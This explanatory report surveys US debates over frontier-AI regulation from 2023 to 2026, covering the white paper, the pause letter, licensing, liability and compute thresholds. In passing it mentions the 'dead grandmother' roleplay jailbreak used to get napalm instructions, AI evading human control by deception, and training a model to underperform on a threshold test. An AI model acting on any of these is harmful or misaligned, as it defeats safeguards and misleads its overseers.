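# Frontier-model regulation proposals circulating in Washington in mid-2023

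## Why a few AI models were singled out for regulation

Frontier AI regulation is government oversight of the most capable general-purpose AI models, as distinct from rules for particular uses of AI such as hiring or lending. It became a subject of debate in Washington in 2023. In the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, companies, think tanks, campaigners and members of Congress gave US officials competing proposals, ranging from a pause on training to voluntary self-governance. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, instructed federal agencies on AI safety, competition, civil rights and other matters, and directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

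Much of the argument was about whether government should regulate only what people do with AI, or also step in earlier and regulate how companies build and release certain models.

### The terms

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version in 2023, is an example. A developer makes a foundation model by training it. For a language model, this means having the model predict the next word or part of a word over and over in an enormous body of text, and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, slightly each time to improve the predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's help.

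Compute, or training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Deployment means making the trained model available to others. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through a chatbot or an interface for other companies' software, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published on 6 July 2023, used "frontier model" only for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. Anderljung and colleagues did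 not think any model then in use had such capabilities, but they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might, and they wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew for certain.

"Frontier AI Regulation" excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones, from its definition of frontier models. Researchers had once set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found more than 40,000 candidates. The paper leaves out such programs on the grounds that ordinary law can more easily target someone who builds a dangerous tool on purpose. It also describes its definition as too loose for a statute. The simplest fix it discusses is a training-compute threshold, with 10^26 FLOP as the example.

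### The white paper's three problems

The white paper had 24 authors, including academics, think-tank researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim, according to a note on its first page. They accepted that rules for particular sectors are valuable, but argued that such rules would probably miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

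Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples are unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute this reading. Even without sudden jumps, prediction would be difficult because people keep finding abilities after a model's release. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a follow-up article, that researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. Customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on specialised data, or connect it to a search engine or other software. So a test on release day measures abilities that will change, and a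 regulator who watches only hospitals or power plants may be watching the wrong users.

Preventing misuse of a deployed model is also difficult. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Anderljung and Korinek recount that in April 2023 a user got ChatGPT to give instructions for making napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story. Better training may close such gaps, but it will not help when the same output is harmless or harmful depending on facts the developer never sees. For example, a company writing internal communications and a propagandist both want well-written text.

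The last problem is that these models can spread beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. They might get it because the developer published the weights, a competitor reproduced the work, or somebody stole it.

LLaMA, a language model from Meta, was the white paper's most recent example. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. On 3 March a download link for the whole model appeared on the 4chan forum, as Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Users put copies on other sites, Meta filed takedown requests, and the programmer Simon Willison got one version running on a MacBook.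 That month Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT. They soon took Alpaca offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code to replicate it stayed public.

Neither model was dangerous in the white paper's sense. Alpaca was a poor copy, and the paper cites research suggesting that the method used to make it does not reproduce the larger model's capabilities. The paper also cautions that its cases may not be typical. The leak is good evidence only of how quickly a developer can permanently lose control of a model.

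Meta's LLaMA model also got the attention of Congress. On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They granted that open models let more people find and fix flaws and could keep a few firms from dominating AI, but complained that Meta seemed to have done little to restrain LLaMA. As an example, they said that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be the reader's son and begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

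The three problems are worse in combination. Suppose a company releases a model without knowing that it can help someone make a pathogen. The safeguards fail, or someone downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. Copies then reach criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises, and the company cannot recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight has to begin during development, especially because a thief can take the weights before release.

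For a remedy they proposed three building blocks:

- **Standards.** Experts, companies and civil society would work out what a responsible developer must do. At a minimum, developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, decide on release according to the results and keep monitoring afterwards.
- **Visibility for regulators.** Officials would learn who is building what, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
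- **Compliance.** The options ran from voluntary certification, through fines by a supervisory authority, to licences.

The paper argued that governments could start on standards and visibility immediately, but reserved licences for the highest-risk activities. The proposal's weak point was testing, because the standards depend on evaluations that can detect dangerous capabilities, and the paper acknowledged that no robust, comprehensive set of these existed.

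### The case for regulating uses

Most opponents of model-level rules still wanted some regulation of AI. They argued that harm occurs when someone uses a model, and that the law already governs much of what people might use one for.

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, given to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Montgomery (2023) argued that regulating the technology apart from its application "would be a serious error". She compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or an airplane, although the rules for those products do not depend on the wrench. She asked for strict rules for high-stakes uses such as credit, housing and employment, and light ones for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that government consider licensing and testing for models above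 a threshold of capability, according to Akin Gump's (2023) summary. Montgomery later wrote in The Hill that the Federal Railroad Administration knows railroads and a new AI agency would not.

On 25 April 2023, the heads of four federal agencies issued a joint statement that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices, according to EPIC's *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023). Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said in the announcement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In May 2022, the CFPB had told lenders that having an overly complex algorithm did not excuse them from explaining a refusal of credit. Adam Thierer (2023), of the free-market R Street Institute, argued that agencies can use product recalls and the law on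 unfair and deceptive practices against proven harms, and that Congress should exhaust those tools before it adds a new bureaucracy or licences.

The four agencies' statement is strong evidence on lending, hiring, fraud and competition. But the agencies do not police pathogens, and the white paper's worst cases fall outside their work.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was thanked in the white paper for his feedback, but he rejected its approach four days after it was published. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a model is a mathematical function and does nothing until someone connects it to something. Because it is general-purpose, nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that for a computer or a pen. In his view, the only way to make a model "safe" is to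 keep its weights from the public and offer a restricted service instead, which leaves full access with a few companies and anyone who steals from them. If AI becomes as powerful as the white paper warns, Howard thought, that imbalance would itself be the catastrophe. He preferred to guard the places where harm becomes physical. Securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, he thought, but much smaller and less invasive than policing the world's computers.

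I think this is the best form of the opposing case, and part of it is common ground.

 

Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen for dangerous sequences. Anderljung and Korinek grant that cyberattacks, criminal impersonation and the release of pathogens are already crimes, and that rules on use can deal with many of the problems. They take aviation as their example, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and passengers. The remaining dispute is over harms so large, or caused by people so hard for the law to reach, that punishment afterwards does little good.

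Howard and Anderljung and colleagues agree that model weights are easy to copy. Howard reasons that control will therefore fail and will leave honest users worse off than thieves. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that models should be controlled before release. Who is right depends a good deal on how many people can train such a model. If only a handful of companies can, government can find them. According to the white paper, if millions of actors could do it, more effort should go into regulating use and defending against misuse. Howard expected volunteers to pool their gaming hardware over the internet, which would make limits on compute unenforceable.

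The evidence from 2023 supported the white paper on this point. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said at a September webinar, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 expensive Nvidia chips and that "very few companies and countries" could work at that scale. But the small number of developers does not settle the matter, because Meta was one of those few companies and a single release or leak is enough to spread a model widely.

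Some critics looked for a middle way. One contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* argued that existing law does not cover some privacy invasions, manipulation and political misinformation, and that Congress should pass laws against those harms rather than regulate the models. Lieu's experience is a reason not to rely on such laws alone. His bill on facial recognition, a single application, took more than two years to draft, and he concluded that Congress lacks the capacity to legislate separately for each use of AI. He wanted expert regulators but had no fixed view on whether they should work in one new agency or several existing ones.

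The dispute outlasted the executive order. After Biden left office, Thierer repeated the existing-law argument to a House committee, again citing the four agencies. A July 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment instead proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, much as US law regulates banks and insurers, arguing that rules for models and rules for uses may both miss the most distinctive risks.

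### March to October 2023

The people making these arguments fell into five loose groups. Among the companies, OpenAI and IBM publicly disagreed about what to regulate, and Meta defended open release. Think-tank researchers wrote many of the detailed proposals. The Centre for the Governance of AI was prominent on the white paper, and R Street took the opposing side. Campaigners included EPIC, a privacy group, and the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, gathered signatures for a statement on extinction risk. In Congress, Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman and Montgomery. Blumenthal wanted to act early because, he told the hearing, "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" (IAPP, *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*). White House staff negotiated with the companies and prepared the order.

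The groups overlapped. Anton Korinek, an economist who co-wrote the white paper, interviewed Lieu at the Brookings event, and both men had signed the extinction statement. Other participants had different concerns. Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2023), who had recently left a White House post where he worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, spoke to senators about automated systems and people's rights. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2023) warned them that transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles were "half-measures" that could leave lawmakers thinking they had done enough.

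| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan |
| 8 March | Venkatasubramanian testifies to the Senate |
| March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models |
| 25 April | Four federal agencies say existing law covers automated systems |
| 16 May | Altman and Montgomery testify to the Senate |
| May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk |
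| 6 June | Blumenthal and Hawley write to Meta about LLaMA |
| June | Lieu introduces a bipartisan bill for a national AI commission |
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues publish the white paper |
| 10 July | Howard publishes his reply |
| July | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| 12 September | Hartzog testifies to the Senate; Thierer argues for using existing law first |
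| 14 September | Brookings holds its event on frontier AI regulation |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

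## Pausing training: the March 2023 open letter and its policy recommendations

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* was an open letter, dated 22 March 2023, to everyone developing advanced AI. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several other nonprofits and with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

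The signatories wanted every AI lab to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would audit the protocols. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of their compute. The signatories said that point had come.

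### How a pause would have worked

The letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed definition. On 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that most researchers considered total training compute a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not propose a number. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so an official would have had to get the figure from the company or rely on an outside estimate.

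The letter also gave no method of verification, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, supplied part of one. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies made or owned such chips. Governments could therefore monitor data centres and require chips with built-in software that would alert regulators to an unauthorised large training run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) later argued similarly that inspectors can find large computing clusters and that a government can withhold chips but not data or algorithms.

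This system existed only as a design. Even in 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues judged in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for verifying how countries use their AI chips was mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. A pause among a few American companies would have been easier to verify because inspectors could have examined company records, but some agency would have needed the authority to send them.

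The pause also had no clear end point. The letter set a minimum of six months. In its April brief, the institute wrote that labs should pause until they had protocols ensuring safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which might take years or prove impossible. It also expected governments to need more than six months to do their part.

### What the brief asked of governments

The institute published "Policymaking in the Pause" on 12 April, recommending seven measures for governments to adopt whether or not the labs stopped training.

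The most demanding recommendation was mandatory auditing and certification. Officials would accredit independent auditors and forbid developers to deploy certain systems without a certificate. The rule would cover general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would test for dangers such as use in weapons, and the developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained. The institute borrowed the idea from the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act. The United States had only the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute complained that this framework let an organisation "accept" a risk it was creating for society.

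The brief also recommended regulating access to computing power, which would have added a check before training. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised compute, and sellers of high-performance hardware and cloud computing would have to verify their customers' identities. The brief cited an estimate by Ben Cottier, of the research group Epoch, that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next closest model and 7,000% more than GPT-3. The US already required licences to export many of the relevant components, but only to certain destinations, so officials could learn little from them about large clusters being assembled in the US. Some Chinese companies had avoided the export controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

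The institute adopted a 2021 blueprint for a national AI agency by the economist Anton Korinek, who later co-wrote the July white paper. The agency would decide which systems to oversee, order impact assessments and act on the risks they revealed. The institute added a duty to record AI safety incidents, such as a facial recognition error that leads to an innocent person's arrest.

The brief proposed that governments require developers to watermark their models to discourage leaks. A developer can insert identifying information into the weights, or train the model to respond in a distinctive way to particular inputs. The institute gave the example of LLaMA, whose leaker Meta had still not identified. If each approved researcher had received a copy with a different mark, Meta might have traced the source. But marking the copies would not have let Meta recover them, so the measure works mainly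 by deterring people who fear a lawsuit.

The request for research money was the easiest to carry out, since it needed only a budget. Private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while an estimated 100 people worldwide, which the institute considered probably a lower bound, worked full time on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions. The institute wanted more public funding for three kinds of work: getting systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, making them reliable in unexpected circumstances, and explaining how they reach their outputs. It also recommended that if governments set up national AI laboratories, at least 25% of the resources go to technical safety projects.

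The brief recommended that officials fund and adopt standards for AI-generated content that would show where a picture, recording or text came from and whether anyone had altered it. It also called for legislatures to extend laws like California's 2019 rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. Because a general-purpose assistant might favour a certain airline or a more profitable drug when its developer had a financial interest, the brief said users should at least be told of the conflict. A lawyer or financial adviser who relied on AI would have to demonstrate beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met duties of loyalty and care comparable to a human's, or take responsibility for the breach.

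### Liability and the Section 230 bill

The brief's remaining recommendation, fourth on its list, was to make developers pay for harm their models cause. In an ordinary accident case, the injured person often has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is hard to prove with AI because developers do not fully understand how their models behave, and customers use them in ways that nobody foresaw.

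The institute wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems for critical functions. A victim would have to show that the system caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer had authorised, even implicitly, another company to deploy the system, the two could be jointly and severally liable. For example, if a travel company built a booking assistant on someone else's model and the assistant lost a customer's money, the customer could collect the full amount from either company, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between themselves.

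The brief described the purpose as imposing a cost on developers who fail to exercise "necessary diligence". That standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability, which would also make developers pay when they had taken every reasonable precaution. The argument for strict liability is that it gives even careful developers a reason to look for dangers that no court would have expected them to find. This argument is weaker for the disasters that most worried the institute, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a court can do little if nobody can establish which model the culprits used.

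On 14 June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a narrower proposal, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Section 230 of the Communications Act largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over what other people post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but generally cannot sue Facebook. A chatbot's answer is harder to classify, because a user supplies the prompt and the company's model produces the words. Legal experts and lawmakers already questioned whether the immunity would cover AI-created works, according to Axios' *First look* (2023), and the senators presented their bill as a clarification.

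The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) is less than a page long. Under the bill, an online service would lose its immunity from any civil claim or criminal charge, under federal or state law, if the conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce novel text, images, audio or other media from a person's prompts or data. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), the bill would remove "publisher" immunity, which protects a service from being treated as the author of someone else's content. The bill would keep a separate protection for companies that take down objectionable material in good faith.

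Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as the main example. Victims would be able to sue AI companies, but the bill did not create a new right to compensation. They would still have had to prove a claim under existing law, such as defamation. The institute's proposal would have made winning easier, whereas the senators' bill would only have stopped a company from using Section 230 to have the case dismissed.

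The bill was broad in another respect, because the phrase "use or provision" could cover a social network that merely used generative AI somewhere in its service, as well as the company that built the model. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reports that in December a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Americans for Prosperity told Senate leaders that the bill would "threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation". On 13 December Senator Josh Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, Hawley's office reported in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

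### The objections to a pause

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". According to Kahn, Ng objected that AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, and that there was no realistic way to stop training without government enforcement. Ng thought enforcement would be even worse, because governments would be halting a technology they did not understand, which he considered anti-competitive and a bad precedent. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, would address the concern about enforcement only for people who trust governments to run one.

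Voluntary agreement looked unlikely. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would not comply and preferred regulation, according to Prakash (2023). OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not then training a new version of GPT-4. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. No such commitment followed, so this belief was not tested.

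Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a pause because "it will simply benefit China". He told the same interviewer that AI's dangers might be worse than people were saying, but he wanted industry to write its own guidelines. *America Pausing AI Sparks Concerns About China Making Gains* (Fung and Commander, 2023) quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who thought Chinese companies were behind American ones on large language models but "certainly working hard". The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was not long enough for others to catch up, and that nobody wins by developing a system they cannot control.

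The first part of that answer was reasonable for a pause of exactly six months, but it does not help with one that lasts until developers can prove their systems safe. Fortune (2023) offered another reply in April, which was that China had just drafted its own rules that would require companies to submit generative AI for a security assessment before offering it to the public. But those rules restricted public release, and a Chinese company could have kept training larger models while waiting for approval.

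Other critics thought that the letter was about the wrong dangers. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said the harm comes from what people and corporations do with automated systems now, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege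 that some of us don't have". Reuters also noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter exaggerated what AI products could do and so would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

The institute replied that present and future harms both deserved attention, and that it had supported the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. "Policymaking in the Pause" partly supports this reply, since it covers discriminatory credit scoring, voice-cloning scams and biased recommendations. But none of its seven recommendations addresses labour practices, and a pause on new models would have done nothing about the ones already in use.

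### From a pause to licences

The next major statement avoided these disputes by proposing no policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence declaration that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. No leader from Meta signed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted that many of the prominent signatories had not signed the March letter. The statement is strong evidence that the heads of three leading labs were willing to call extinction a serious risk, but it gave Congress no indication of what they would accept to reduce that risk.

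The Future of Life Institute supported the one-sentence statement on AI risk. Its *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* called for treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons, audits before large training runs, and approval before deployment, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's. It also called on governments to prohibit open publication of the most powerful models unless they met especially strict requirements. The institute still wanted a pause, but two months after the open letter it saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

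By autumn the Future of Life Institute had shifted its emphasis to permanent rules. When the letter's six months ran out in September, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) recommended registering large accumulations of computing hardware, auditing powerful systems, and requiring licences to deploy them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and observed that no new laws had passed.

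Max Tegmark, the institute's president, presented the programme to the Senate on 24 October at one of the AI Insight Forums convened by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) divided AI into narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems and uncontrollable systems, or "superintelligence", which would far exceed people at almost every mental task. Developers would need an independent audit and a licence before deploying highly capable general-purpose systems, and would have to prove that the systems were suitable. They could not get a licence for uncontrollable AI, even to develop it, until adequate safeguards existed. Tegmark also asked for mandatory cybersecurity standards, registration of large training runs, a central federal authority and more research funding. He wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230's liability protection does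 not cover AI-generated content, even when a user wrote the prompt.

The licensing plan had the same purpose as the pause but no fixed time limit. It would let most development continue and stop one category for as long as necessary. Tegmark argued that this would also protect the industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years, and an AI disaster might have a similar effect.

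Six days later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It contained at least partial counterparts to most of the April recommendations, but it did not pause training.

| April 2023 recommendation | Closest measure in the order | What the order left out |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits and certification | Developers of the most powerful models report safety test results | Independent auditors; a certificate before deployment |
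| Regulated access to compute | Companies report large training runs and computing clusters | Approval before training |
| National AI agency | A White House AI council and chief AI officers in agencies | A new regulator |
| Liability | None | Any change in who pays for harm |
| Measures against leaks | Developers report how they protect model weights | Compulsory watermarking of models |
| Safety research funding | A pilot programme giving researchers computing power and data | A 25% share for safety |
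| Standards for AI-generated content | Federal guidance on labelling and authenticating content | A general duty to disclose chatbots |

Biden could not have put all of the missing measures in place alone, because a new regulator or a change to Section 230 needed an act of Congress.

### Later calls to stop or slow down

The Future of Life Institute returned to the idea on 22 October 2025 with a *Statement on Superintelligence*, reproduced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton, Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The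 institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

The 2023 letter had set a minimum length for the pause and used an existing model as the threshold. The new statement had no dates and targeted AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This leaves ordinary development alone but is harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure compute during a training run, while nobody can be sure that a system is superintelligent until it exists. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark said this meant 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result.

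*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development, but did not ask any company to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The 2023 letter had demanded a halt first and left verification for later, whereas the employees wanted the means of slowing down to be ready before anyone decided to use them.

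"Pacing" is vaguer than "pause", and policy researchers soon tried to define it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. Fist and colleagues proposed thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, and warned that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

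The two groups also returned to Schmidt's objection. Fist and colleagues think that rules on American companies alone could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese competitors. Lifland and colleagues argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced work to steal. If most of China's progress comes from copying, Schmidt's objection is much weaker.

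In September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed it, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) gave a reason that the institute had also given in 2023: most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

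## Deciding which models are covered: thresholds of computing power

A rule that applies before a model is trained needs a test that doesn't depend on examining the model. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to assess risks before they got access to large amounts of compute, and Tegmark wanted to forbid some development without a licence. In an appendix on how a law might define frontier models, Anderljung and colleagues therefore looked for a definition that a developer could check against its plans.

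A company's plans for training a model mainly cover the training data, the algorithm and the amount of compute. Data quality and algorithm design have no agreed unit of measurement, and companies guard the details, but compute is a single number. Companies calculate it in advance because training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips. It is also somewhat related to what the finished model can do, although particular skills are hard to predict.

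Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, added practical reasons for using compute. A company that cuts compute to stay under a threshold, while using the same algorithm, gets a worse model, so it gains little. It could more easily evade a threshold based on a particular test, by training the model to do badly on it. A cloud provider can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or designs. Since compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups.

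### How to estimate a model's compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each weight and token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies an input by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

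Meta released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, in July 2023. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The white paper's example threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is about 120 times higher. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold.

Only the developer has the full records of a training run. If it does not publish N and D, outsiders can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, then allowing for the time the chips spend waiting. If they do not know the hardware either, they have to estimate compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

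A company could still be unsure what to count, because there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. They leave out test runs and post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or improve it at particular tasks. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. In a longer version of Heim's paper, Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, because developers fine-tune models so often that reporting every version would be a great burden.

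### The white paper's options

The simplest option in the white paper's appendix was a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. That figure was already in the first version, dated 6 July 2023, and a footnote put the cost of that much compute at nearly $100 million or more. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested using it for a blanket exemption, so that academics and small companies could be certain the rules did not apply to them. But as algorithms improve, the same number of operations will produce a more capable model, and dangerous models may start to appear below a fixed threshold.

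To address this, the paper proposed a threshold that falls over time. A formula could lower it according to how well new models did on standard tests, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Companies would still have a number to plan with, though they would have to track its changes.

Another option was to set the threshold at the most capable model that testing had shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Regulators could exempt models they expected to be less capable and regulate only those they expected to be more capable. The exempt group would grow as tests showed more capable models to be safe. But regulators would have to predict how capable a new model would be, and it might surpass the safe one with less compute and data because of a better algorithm. To judge whether it would, they would need the company's most sensitive technical information.

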